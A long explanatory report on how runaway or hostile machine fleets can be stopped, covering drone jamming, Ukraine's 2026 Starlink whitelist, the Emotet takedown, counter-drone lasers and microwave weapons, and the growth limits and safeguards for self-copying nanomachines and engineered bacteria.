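The same formula supports Auterion's claim that a closely spaced swarm is hard to jam. If two drones are 50 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is a kilometre away, each drone receives its neighbour's signal 400 times more strongly than the jamming. The jammer may then cut the swarm off from its operator, who is further away, while the drones continue to coordinate. This is nearly the worst result for a runaway swarm, because the jamming also blocks the operator's stop command.

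A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. It unwinds the thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture. Jamming satellite navigation does not help much either, because the pilot can steer by the picture. The cable's length limits the drone's range, and it can snag or break.

Onboard navigation also weakens jamming. A drone that compares its camera's view of the ground with stored images can follow a route without satellites or a pilot, so jamming it only prevents anyone from calling it back.

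Manufacturers' servers and charging docks matter more for robots on the ground. DJI's servers relayed commands to thousands of robot vacuums, so the company could in principle have used the servers to stop the whole fleet. If it had only switched the servers off, a vacuum that stored its map on board might have finished cleaning the room. Locking a charging dock is slower still, because the robot can keep running until its battery is empty.

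### How Ukraine cut off Russia's Starlink terminals

The largest known case of stopping machines by withholding a service took place in Ukraine in February 2026 and involved Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, and its terminals are about the size of a folded newspaper, according to Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*. A terminal on a drone lets a pilot steer it by live video from hundreds of kilometres away. Russian forces had begun fitting terminals to attack drones to get past Ukraine's jamming of GPS and radio signals, according to *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026).

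US sanctions prohibit selling Starlink to Russia. But Russian units bought terminals through middlemen, who activated the accounts in the names of people in other countries (The Insider's *No connection*). On 27 January a drone reportedly steered through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

The cut-off then took just over a week:

1. Ukraine's defence ministry contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports of Starlink drones over Ukrainian cities, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*.
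2. By 31 January a speed limit was in force, which cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour.
3. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals. Every terminal not on it would lose service.
4. The first version of the list included terminals that owners had submitted by the end of 3 February.
5. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell sharply on 4 February, and Fedorov said the next day that the Russian terminals were blocked.

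Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers decided to verify Starlink terminals, and SpaceX enforced the decision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. SpaceX controlled the service but did not know who was holding each terminal, so it needed Ukraine to find out which ones belonged to its own people. Ukraine had no control over the satellites and could not have enforced the decision alone.

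### Telling friendly terminals from hostile ones

The speed limit was quick to introduce because it required no information about owners. Accounts differ on the threshold, which the analyst Ivan Stupak put at 70 kilometres an hour in an interview quoted by Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*. The limit was also crude, since a drone flying at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) would stay below either reported threshold, while a Ukrainian medical team driving along a main road could lose its connection.

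SpaceX could see where each terminal was, but location did not reliably show which side was using it, because Ukrainian and Russian positions near the front were often mixed together. A list of hostile terminals would have required someone to identify each one first. The approved list avoided that by requiring every legitimate owner to register. Soldiers submitted their terminals' identification numbers through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Civilians had to go to a public service centre, and companies were to use a government website.

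This is a useful model for a fleet whose faulty or stolen units won't identify themselves. The service blocks a stray machine without anyone having to find it, as long as the machine is not on the list. Legitimate users who register late are also blocked until they do.

### Who lost service by mistake

Some Ukrainian units lost service. The combat officer Tetiana Chornovol wrote that the shutdown left two of her positions without communications until her unit brought in another system. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said the problems affected units that had been slow to submit lists of privately bought terminals (UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*).

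Such terminals were common. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 30,000 Starlink systems that Ukraine uses, and quotes a service member who said half the equipment was "off the books". The Insider counts about 200,000 terminals in the country, only half of which arrived through official channels. Its count seems to include civilian terminals as well as the army's.

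The registration process made mistakes harder to correct. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence updated the list once a day and told owners to allow up to 48 hours (*How to complete Starlink verification*). Owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list, so a unit could submit its terminals on time and still not know whether they would work the next morning. Power cuts after Russian attacks also caused queues at the service centres.

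The number of terminals blocked by mistake is unknown. Beskrestnov said the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). He was responsible for the issue at the ministry, so he had reason to give an optimistic account, but a Ukrainian drone pilot also said his terminal had worked as soon as his unit registered it.

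### How well the cut-off worked

Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 per cent and then stayed at 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level (Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*). The measurements came from the internet analyst Doug Madory and the network company Cloudflare, neither of which ran the cut-off. They confirm that the cut-off was large and fast, but not that three-quarters of the terminals were Russian, because unregistered Ukrainian terminals also lost service and some users send far more data than others.

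The evidence about drones is less direct. Rubikon, a Russian drone centre, had regularly posted videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The Insider found that Rubikon had posted none since the start of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that a type of drone that had been attacking their supply routes had disappeared.

The evidence that the cut-off halted Russian ground attacks is weaker. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any of the next seven days. But Russia averaged about 180 attacks a day in January and February, which suggests that 1 February was unusually busy. The number also began to fall on 2 February, before the approved list took effect.

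Russia began to replace the service within days. OSW reports that by 9 February it was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own satellites and, to steer its drones, making more use of networks in which each device passes signals to the next. The replacement terminals were worse, and soldiers complained that the dishes were large, lost their signal in wind or rain, and needed a code from the internet before they could connect to it.

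Others tried to get onto the approved list. Two people in Kyiv registered 76 terminals for Russian intelligence, first under their own names and later with forged passports, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU has exposed two russian collaborators*. A post office employee helped them get around the checks. Investigators then had all 76 terminals disabled together because the same two people had registered them. A Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations of this kind.

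A Ukrainian hacker group exploited the demand by setting up fake registration services on the messaging app Telegram. It collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

### When the same limit hit Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's own fast drones had kept flying with Starlink because SpaceX exempted special military accounts, which use a military version of the service called Starshield, from the speed limit. On the night of 14 October 2026 the exemption stopped working. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that drones lost their connection at speeds that varied between units from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, and that by the next day the limit was about 160.

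Nobody has accepted responsibility. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House (Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). Reuters noted that the Wall Street Journal's sources said Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered it. Musk said the US government decides on any limits, while the US secretary of state said such decisions were up to SpaceX. A specialist at a Ukrainian charity that supplies drones thought a software fault was possible.

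Ukraine's defence minister said on 24 October that terminals were again keeping stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). By mid-November the limits were back along the front and in Russian-occupied areas (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*). Two Ukrainian military sources told the Kyiv Independent on 27 November that the limits had caused heavy drone losses and forced the army to cancel missions. One of them said the limits applied only over occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

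The limits also hampered some of the fast interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against incoming attack drones, because a speed limit applies to attackers and defenders alike. Ukraine did not control the exemption that could have spared its interceptors.

The case also shows that cutting a drone's link in flight can be unsafe, because whoever cuts it does not choose where the drone comes down. One of the drones affected, the FP-2, can carry 200 kilograms. To stop a stray fleet safely, a service provider would need to know what each machine does when it loses its link, or at least give the machines time to land before ending the connection.

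Repeated cut-offs also encourage users to depend less on the service. One Ukrainian drone unit told Militarnyi that everybody had known this day would come, and that it had other systems that did not need Starlink.

### Emotet and the clean-up of hijacked devices

Police can sometimes use a gentler method to stop large numbers of devices that criminals have hijacked. If the devices regularly contact a server for instructions, whoever takes over that server can send them a harmless update. Police did this with Emotet, a malicious program that criminals had spread to Windows computers and used to install other malware.

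It worked in four steps:

1. Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers at intervals to collect instructions and updates.
2. In January 2021 police in several countries took control of those servers.
3. They replaced the criminals' update with a file of their own, which the infected computers downloaded automatically.
4. The new file made the computers contact police servers instead of the criminals, and it uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021.

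American investigators counted more than 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. The police file probably reached fewer, because some owners would already have cleaned or replaced their machines. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the police took over its servers. Its operators distributed a new version through TrickBot, another malicious program that already controlled many computers. The clean-up had deleted Emotet from the devices, but the people who wrote it and other ways of infecting computers remained.

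The method would suit hijacked robots that depend on a central server. It would not work against an infection that spread directly between neighbouring robots, as the researchers who studied Unitree's machines feared, because there might be no server to take over. Timing also matters more than it does with computers, because removing a program from a drone in flight could hurt someone. A drone should receive such an update only after it has landed.

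### Nets, guns and interceptor drones

When a machine doesn't rely on a service that can be cut off, somebody has to catch or break it. A net fired from a launcher or carried by another drone tangles a flying drone's rotors. If the drone with the net can hold the weight, it carries its target away so that nothing falls on the people below. But nets work only at short range and on small machines.

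An interceptor drone rams its target or explodes beside it. Ukraine relies on fast interceptors against Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which Reuters says are used in nightly strikes. Guns are cheaper per shot, but bullets that miss can cause harm where they land, which is one reason Estonia's gunners often cannot fire.

A laser's light reaches the target almost instantly, but it has to heat one spot until something fails before the operator can aim at the next target. Centrum.cz's *49 dronů, jediný pulz*, a Czech news report, cites a US Government Accountability Office technical overview as saying that a laser usually affects one target at a time, while a microwave beam can affect several.

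### The saturation sum

A weapon that handles one target at a time has a limit that does not depend on how accurate it is. If each target takes t seconds and the drones are within reach for T seconds, the weapon can deal with at most

T / t

of them. A defence that needs five seconds per target can stop 12 drones in a 60-second window. If 100 arrive together, 88 get through even if every shot works.

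| Defence | Drones stopped in 60 seconds | Drones that get through out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One target every 10 seconds | 6 | 94 |
| One target every 5 seconds | 12 | 88 |
| One target every 2 seconds | 30 | 70 |
| Ten targets at once, every 5 seconds | All 100, after 50 seconds | 0 |

The time a weapon has to stop drones depends on its range and their speed. A drone flying straight at the weapon at 15 metres a second takes 60 seconds to cover the last 900 metres. At 400 kilometres an hour it takes about eight seconds, which leaves time to stop only one drone.

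The number of drones that defenders can stop rises in proportion to the number of weapons. Nine weapons that each need five seconds per shot could stop all 100 slow drones, as long as no two fire at the same one. If each shot has only an 80 per cent chance of working, those nine would stop about 86 in the minute. Interceptor drones partly avoid this limit because many can fly at once, but defenders are then limited by how many interceptors they have ready and how many pilots can steer them.

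Ukraine's large air defence combines many of these methods. According to OSW, Ukraine's air force said that the defenders destroyed 382 of the 408 drones Russia used in an attack on 7 February 2026, or 94 per cent, which left 26. Over the week to 10 February, the defenders claimed to have neutralised 1,218 of 1,399 drones, or 87 per cent, which left 181. These are one side's wartime claims, and the drones did not all arrive at the same place at the same time.

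### How microwave weapons differ from jammers

A high-power microwave weapon aims a broad beam of radio energy at drones, creating currents in their circuits that can disrupt the electronics or burn them out. A jammer only drowns out a signal, so a drone guided by a cable or its own navigation can keep flying. A microwave weapon can stop both kinds because they still need working electronics. The Ukrainian news report *Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів*, published by Focus, makes this point about fibre-optic drones.

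The beam can hit every drone inside it at once, which removes the saturation limit if the drones are close enough together. A beam ten degrees wide is about 87 metres across at a distance of 500 metres, enough to cover 49 drones in a square with ten metres between them. If they fly 30 metres apart, the square is 180 metres wide and the operator needs several pulses. A wider beam would cover more drones but deliver less energy to each.

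As with a broadcast stop command, doubling the range takes four times the power, unless the antenna focuses the beam more tightly. The weapon also needs a clear line of sight, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests mobile microwave drone killer system* notes, so a drone behind a building is safe from it. But it uses no ammunition, so it can keep firing as long as its vehicle can generate electricity and get rid of the heat.

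Microwaves also stop a drone more abruptly than jamming does, because a pulse that disables the flight computer disables the landing or return software that jamming leaves working.

### The 49-drone demonstration

The best-known test of a microwave weapon against a swarm took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, Indiana. Epirus (2025), the American company that makes the weapon, said its Leonidas system disabled all 61 drones flown that day, including the last 49, of two types, with a single pulse.

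| Scenario | Drones | Separate engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three from opposite directions | 6 | 2 |
| Two drones close together, stopped one after the other | 2 | 2 |
| One drone dropped inside a chosen safe area | 1 | 1 |
| Three drones at different distances, stopped together | 3 | 1 |
| The swarm | 49 | 1 |

The second scenario may matter most for a fleet with one faulty drone. A spectator chose which of the two drones to stop, and the other stayed in the air unaffected. If that works reliably, an outside operator could stop one faulty drone without bringing down the others.

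"61 out of 61" overstates the evidence for the weapon's reliability, because a single pulse hit 49 of the drones and all 49 would have survived if the weapon had failed. A fairer count is seven successes in seven engagements, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 35 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Epirus also ran the event and announced the results. It invited the audience, which included representatives of the US military and nine allied countries. It said it had arranged the event to give them a good view, within the limits of the site. Axios said it was the only media outlet invited, according to Unmanned Airspace. With these witnesses present, it is hard to doubt that the drones fell. But Epirus's announcement omits the distance to the swarm and the spacing of the drones, the two figures that would show how the weapon might perform elsewhere.

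The weapon was a first-generation model from 2022. Epirus expects its newer version to more than double the range. Focus reports plans for a 30 per cent increase in power, which alone would extend the range by only about 14 per cent. Most of the expected gain would have to come from other changes, such as a tighter beam or more effective pulses.

### Tests by governments

Governments have also run tests but have published few details. In April 2023, the US Air Force's research laboratory tested a microwave weapon called THOR against a swarm of drones at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico. The laboratory, which was also promoting the technology, said the weapon had worked (Defense Daily's *THOR Defeats Swarm of Drones in AFRL Test Last Month, Lab Says*).

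Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in April 2025 that its soldiers had tested a truck-mounted radio-frequency weapon in Wales and stopped more than 100 drones across all the trials. In the largest exercise, a soldier brought down two swarms in a single engagement. The ministry said the weapon had a range of up to one kilometre, which a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover in just over a minute.

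The US Army has tested Epirus's weapon separately, and the Army's test command was to use the data in a report on whether and how to buy more (Defense and Munitions' *Epirus delivers IFPC-HPM systems to US Army*). The test data would be better evidence than a demonstration for guests, but the praise that accompanied the news came from Epirus's chief executive, who also said the company had learned about the system's limitations.

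Field tests at American bases may provide more evidence. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the Pentagon chose three lasers and Leonidas for the tests on 5 October 2026. According to Centrum.cz, military crews will spend a year finding out how much maintenance the weapons need and what they cost to run. Boeing, which makes one of the lasers, says it has disabled nearly 500 drones, but that total covers many demonstrations and does not show how many the laser could stop in a minute.

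Another microwave weapon, from the American company ThinKom, fits on a pickup truck. The US Army has tested it in the field, but Focus found no footage of the results, and the weapon's range is unknown. Focus also notes that Epirus's videos of Leonidas stopping a fibre-optic drone in one or two seconds show it firing at one drone at a time.

### Falling drones and damaged electronics

Most of these methods end with something falling, and a moving drone keeps travelling as it falls. Epirus says its software can time the pulse so that a drone lands in a safe area. That is easier with one drone than with 49 spread across the sky when the pulse arrives.

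A microwave pulse can bring down a drone by disrupting its electronics without damaging them, and the drone might work again after a restart. Somebody therefore has to make its warhead safe, if it has one, then collect the drone and disconnect its battery.

Jamming and microwaves also affect bystanders. A satellite-navigation jammer blocks the signal for every receiver in range, including those in aircraft, ambulances and the operator's own working drones. Near a hospital or an airport, jamming could easily do more harm than a stray camera drone would. According to Centrum.cz, microwave crews have to watch for effects on other electronics in the beam. Lasers do not spread in this way, but a beam that misses its target can dazzle a pilot far beyond it.

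### The price of each stop

Supporters of lasers and microwaves emphasise their low cost per shot. In *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, Scoles says that after decades of hype, these weapons may offer a cheaper answer to an expensive problem. Britain's Ministry of Defence put the cost of one shot from its radio-frequency weapon at 10 pence, far less than any missile.

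That figure leaves out the cost of the weapon. In July 2025 Epirus announced a US Army contract worth about $43.6 million. If the equipment bought with that money stopped 1,000 drones over its lifetime, each stop would cost about $44,000, before adding crews and repairs. If it stopped 100,000, each would cost about $440. A military expert quoted by Focus likewise says that the shots are cheap but the weapons are currently expensive.

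A microwave weapon can therefore make economic sense at a base under constant attack, but much less at a festival or a warehouse that might have one runaway fleet in ten years. Cutting off a service usually costs far less, as Ukraine's approved list did, but it works only if the machines still depend on something that somebody else controls.

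## Machines that copy themselves

Nobody has built a machine that can survive in the open, gather its own materials and energy, and make working copies of itself. A 3D printer can print some of its own plastic parts, but a person still has to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. Computer viruses copy themselves easily, but only onto computers that people have built.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that carries both the equipment and the instructions to build copies of itself. Most proposed safeguards either keep the instructions out of the device or make it depend on an ingredient that it can't find outside a factory.

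### The growth threshold

An operator who stops 40 per cent of an ordinary runaway fleet every hour will clear 1,000 machines within a day. If the machines double in number every hour, the same effort fails. When defenders stop a share s of the machines in each doubling period, the population changes by a factor of

2(1 − s)

so it shrinks only if s is more than half. At 40 per cent the factor is 1.2, and the population grows by a fifth every hour.

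Infrequent sweeps have to be far more thorough than frequent ones. If defenders sweep only once every k doublings, they must stop more than 1 − 1/2^k of the machines each time to shrink the population. For one sweep every ten doublings, that is about 99.9 per cent.

Copying also makes each surviving machine matter more. A shutdown that spares one machine in a million is close to perfect for a fleet of fixed size, but if the machines can copy themselves, 20 doublings multiply the survivors by 1,048,576 and restore the fleet to its original size.

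| Time to make one copy | Time to undo a stop that spared one in a million |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 20 days |
| 1 year | 20 years |

In an interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014), the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix gave a similar example of a factory that copies itself in a day and becomes a billion factories in a month.

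A handful of survivors may still die out by luck. Let p be the chance that defenders stop a machine before it copies itself, and q the chance that all its descendants eventually disappear. Either the defenders stop the machine at once, or it becomes two machines and both of their lines must die out:

q = p + (1 − p)q²

If p is below half, the chance that a single survivor's line dies out is q = p/(1 − p). With p at 40 per cent, that chance is two in three, but the chance that the lines of ten survivors all die out is less than 2 per cent. If p is half or more, every line eventually dies out.

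### Freitas's runaway replicators

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny replicators could spread like pollen and destroy all life on Earth within days. People soon called this scenario "grey goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate how fast it could happen. Robert Freitas worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and his estimate rests on four main assumptions:

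- The smallest workable replicator has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and needs about 100 seconds to copy itself.
- It can digest every kind of living matter. Freitas thinks that such a machine would be very hard to design and is highly unlikely to arise by accident.
- It consists mostly of carbon. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total and are 23 per cent carbon, which is enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators.
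- Building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules of heat.

If nothing slows the replicators down, their total mass M grows from a starting mass M₀ as

M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where t is the time elapsed and τ is the copying time. Getting from one replicator to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms takes about 76τ, or a little over two hours.

Distance would slow the replicators' spread. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut that to six hours, so distance protects much better against an accident than against an attack. Scarce materials could also slow copying. The designs Freitas examined contain far more sulphur than living things, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. A design that used less sulphur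 would avoid much of this delay.

### How heat would reveal them

Freitas's most important limit is heat. The Earth sheds heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and nearly all of that heat now comes from sunlight. Replicators would add their own. Freitas considers the last doubling, in which half of the living world has already gone and the replicators consume the rest. The shortest time it can take without pushing the average surface temperature above T is

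t_last = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P_sun is the heat from sunlight. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, E is about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth warms by 4°C, it can radiate about 10¹⁶ more watts, so the last doubling takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

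| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C warmer than in Freitas's model without replicators) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas chose 4°C because he estimated that a change in climate must reach about that size to be detected immediately. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to notice. He presents 20 months as the time for the whole process, but his equation gives 20 months for the last doubling alone. By his rule, the phase in which heat slows replication lasts about twice as long as that doubling, which would give defenders more than three years.

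The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler calculated that a nearly perfect process might release only 0.1 megajoules, in which case even a cool population could finish within a day or so. Freitas answers that nobody has a design nearly that efficient, and that plants, after a very long evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

Replicators also don't have to stay cool. A population that copied itself as fast as possible would slow down only when its heat began to boil or burn its food. Everyone would notice such a population, but its last doubling could take only 12 days.

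In Freitas's example of a population that holds the temperature at 27°C, the replicators reach the heat limit when they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. By his growth formula, the descendants of a single replicator could reach that mass in under two hours if distance did not slow them. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Defenders would probably miss the start but would have months to act before most of the damage occurred.

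### Slow replicators and airborne ones

Replicators that spread slowly release too little heat to be detected this way. They must still consume living matter faster than it grows back, a rate Freitas puts at between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's total each year. In his heat model, consuming 10 per cent a year warms the Earth by about 0.6°C and consuming 0.4 per cent warms it by less than 0.03°C, neither of which would stand out from ordinary changes in climate.

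To find a slow population, people would have to sample soil, water and air and look for the machines themselves. Freitas expects this to work, because a slow population needs many years to finish. The samplers would have to pick out the replicators from a great many natural particles. A cubic metre of topsoil contains about 2 × 10¹³ bacteria of one broad type alone.

A replicator that floats in the air, runs on sunlight and builds copies of itself from gases would give the least warning. Freitas calculated that a single one could multiply enough to block 1 per cent of sunlight 1.85 days after its release, and nearly all of it by the end of the second day. If instruments first detected the machines at 1 per cent, defenders would have about three and a half hours to stop them. More sensitive dust monitors might detect them earlier.

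Once the dust blocked most of the light, it would have too little power to keep growing exponentially. Freitas proposes clearing it with fine nets carried by defensive nanorobots that cannot copy themselves. Like the dust, these robots do not exist. They would be launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites and would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once.

### Freitas's defences and his critics

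Freitas also estimates how many defensive robots it takes to hold a population of replicators steady. If a defender needs a time t_d to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator copies itself in a time τ, the defenders' total mass must be at least

M_defenders = (t_d / τ) × M_replicators

If a defender takes ten seconds to disable a replicator and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, 100 kilograms of defenders can hold back a tonne of replicators. But the disabling time, t_d, includes the time spent searching. Replicators take longer to find as they become rare, so stopping the last few may take far more defenders than the formula suggests using the t_d from when they were common.

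Defenders have some advantages while an attacker's replicators are still multiplying. They can build their robots in advance, and breaking a complex machine usually takes less effort than making one. But if the attacker waits until the replicators are numerous and then orders them to stop copying and start destroying, only the advantage of building in advance remains in full. Early detection therefore matters most, but Freitas calculates that checking every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring robots and about ten gigawatts of power.

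He made three policy proposals in 2000:

- an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, though not on software simulations or biological work
- continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite, to detect unexplained hot spots
- a long-term research programme on defences, including ways to tell friendly nanorobots from hostile ones

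In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. Finney still had several concerns and did not think the matter settled. Another list member replied that the first military products of nanotechnology would be things like better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons. On that view, even a perfect defence against replicators would not make the technology safe. The same writer thought the battles Freitas described were too simple for a real arms race.

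Freitas did not want to stop nanotechnology as a whole. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle later argued that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. That argument is compatible with a moratorium limited to machines that forage for themselves, but the same objection applies to the moratorium, because the people who worry Freitas are the most likely to ignore it.

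### Machines that hold no plans

Merkle's broadcast architecture prevents escape by keeping the building instructions out of the machines. His first design, in 1992, gave each unit a small computer and enough memory to store its part of a broadcast. By the end of that year he had moved the computing into one large machine, as Freitas and Merkle recount. Copying then works as follows:

1. A central computer, which people control, holds the complete plans.
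2. It breaks them into very simple steps, such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".
3. It broadcasts each step, for example as pressure waves in the liquid around the units.
4. Every unit carries out the step and waits for the next one.
5. After enough steps, each unit has built a copy of itself, and the copy also holds no plans.

Living cells divide the work in a similar way. The nucleus keeps the DNA and sends out instructions for making proteins. Up to ten million simpler structures called ribosomes build the proteins from these instructions and have none of their own.

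An operator can stop the whole population by turning off the transmitter. As with an expiring permission, the machines don't need to receive a stop message, and a hill or jammer that blocks the signal helps stop them. A unit that kept repeating its last arm movement, as the Airspeeder held its last throttle setting, would waste energy but would not build a copy.

The danger then lies in the transmitter, because anyone who takes it over or can imitate its signals can command every unit in range. Jacobstein therefore proposes encrypting the broadcast. Designers would also have to avoid storing a few common routines on board to save time, because each stored routine would make the units less dependent on the signal.

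### Artificial ingredients and copy limits

A designer can also make a replicator depend on a fuel or component that does not exist in nature. Engineers compare this ingredient to a vitamin. An escaped machine might find plenty of carbon and sunlight but could not finish a copy without the ingredient. If each copy needs one special part and a machine escapes with 1,000 of these parts, it can have at most 1,000 descendants. The method fails if a natural substance can replace the ingredient or if somebody supplies it on purpose.

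One proposed system combines both ideas. A robotic arm on one surface builds an arm on another, and the number of arms keeps doubling until both surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, so Freitas and Merkle regard the system as very safe.

A counter could also limit copying. A machine whose counter starts at ten makes a copy, and both machines' counters are then set to nine. Copying stops when all the counters reach zero, at which point there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, machines. Suppose each act of copying has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a machine with a broken counter. Reaching 1,024 machines takes 1,023 copies, so the chance of at least one broken counter is about 0.1 per cent. If the counter starts at 20, the population reaches about a million, and the chance rises to about 65 per cent. One machine with no limit can restart the growth,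 so a counter is reliable only for small populations.

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, included several of these ideas in voluntary guidelines that came from a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The June 2000 version states that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It recommends artificial fuels or "vitamins", dependence on broadcasts, built-in termination dates, and records that let investigators trace each copy.

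To prevent machines from evolving, the guidelines also propose that any machine carrying its own plans should encrypt them, so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A small error in unencrypted plans might produce a slightly different machine that still works, and occasionally one that ignores its limits. A copy with scrambled plans should not be able to build anything. Encryption does not protect the equipment that reads the plans, which can develop faults of its own.

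Freitas and Merkle record that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the encryption idea the most interesting part of the guidelines, but thought they might be "a bit too cautious". In his 2006 version, Jacobstein acknowledges a more serious weakness: a skilled and determined adversary can get round most guidelines and built-in controls. A ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. He therefore wants defences that can detect and disable hostile replicators as well as rules for honest developers.

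### Whether anyone needs free replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing does not need replicators that can live on their own. Drexler (2004) sums up the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to build things from molecules. A factory could use many specialised tools, each making one kind of part, and join small parts into larger ones. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb removed from its socket.

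This was a change of emphasis for Drexler, who had raised the alarm in 1986. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but argued that nobody has a practical reason to build one. Phoenix made the same argument to Open Philanthropy ten years later. He added that grey goo would require a range of difficult technical advances, and said he did not consider it nanotechnology's main threat.

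A factory of specialised tools makes an accident much less likely because it contains no free replicators that could escape. Someone might still build replicators deliberately. Jacobstein thinks terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, modify safer systems to spread in nature.

It also leaves open the possibility of larger replicators. A contributor to the online discussion *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that self-copying machines of ordinary size would have much the same practical effect as tiny ones, even if they took longer to double. The growth threshold partly supports this, because it is the same for machines of any size. But slower copying gives defenders much more time to respond. If they miss one machine in a million, the population recovers in half an hour if copying takes 100 seconds, and in 20 years if it takes a year. Large machines that must mine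 metal and make computer chips are also much easier to find than machines the size of dust.

### Genetic kill switches

Engineered bacteria are the nearest existing equivalent of self-copying machines with an off switch. Biologists can alter them so that they die if they leave the laboratory. One simple design works like this:

1. Biologists add a gene for a toxin to the bacteria, and a second gene for a protein that blocks the toxin gene.
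2. The protein can block the gene only while it holds a particular chemical, which the biologists mix into the bacteria's food.
3. If bacteria escape, they no longer receive the chemical. Each division also halves the amount left in a cell.
4. The protein lets go of the toxin gene, and the cell makes the toxin and dies.

The chemical acts as a heartbeat signal and the blocking protein as a watchdog timer, so nobody has to find the escaped cells or send them a message to shut them down.

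The numbers are much larger than in any fleet of machines. A litre of dense culture can contain about 10¹² bacteria. If the switch failed in only one cell in 100 million, 10,000 cells would survive a spill of that size. With enough food and a division every 20 minutes, they could restore the original number in about nine hours. (The failure rate is an illustration. In practice, most escaped laboratory bacteria would find less food and more competition.)

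Mutation makes the switch less reliable over time. A dividing cell sometimes miscopies its DNA, and an error in the toxin gene can leave the cell with a toxin that doesn't work. The cell then passes the broken switch on to its descendants.

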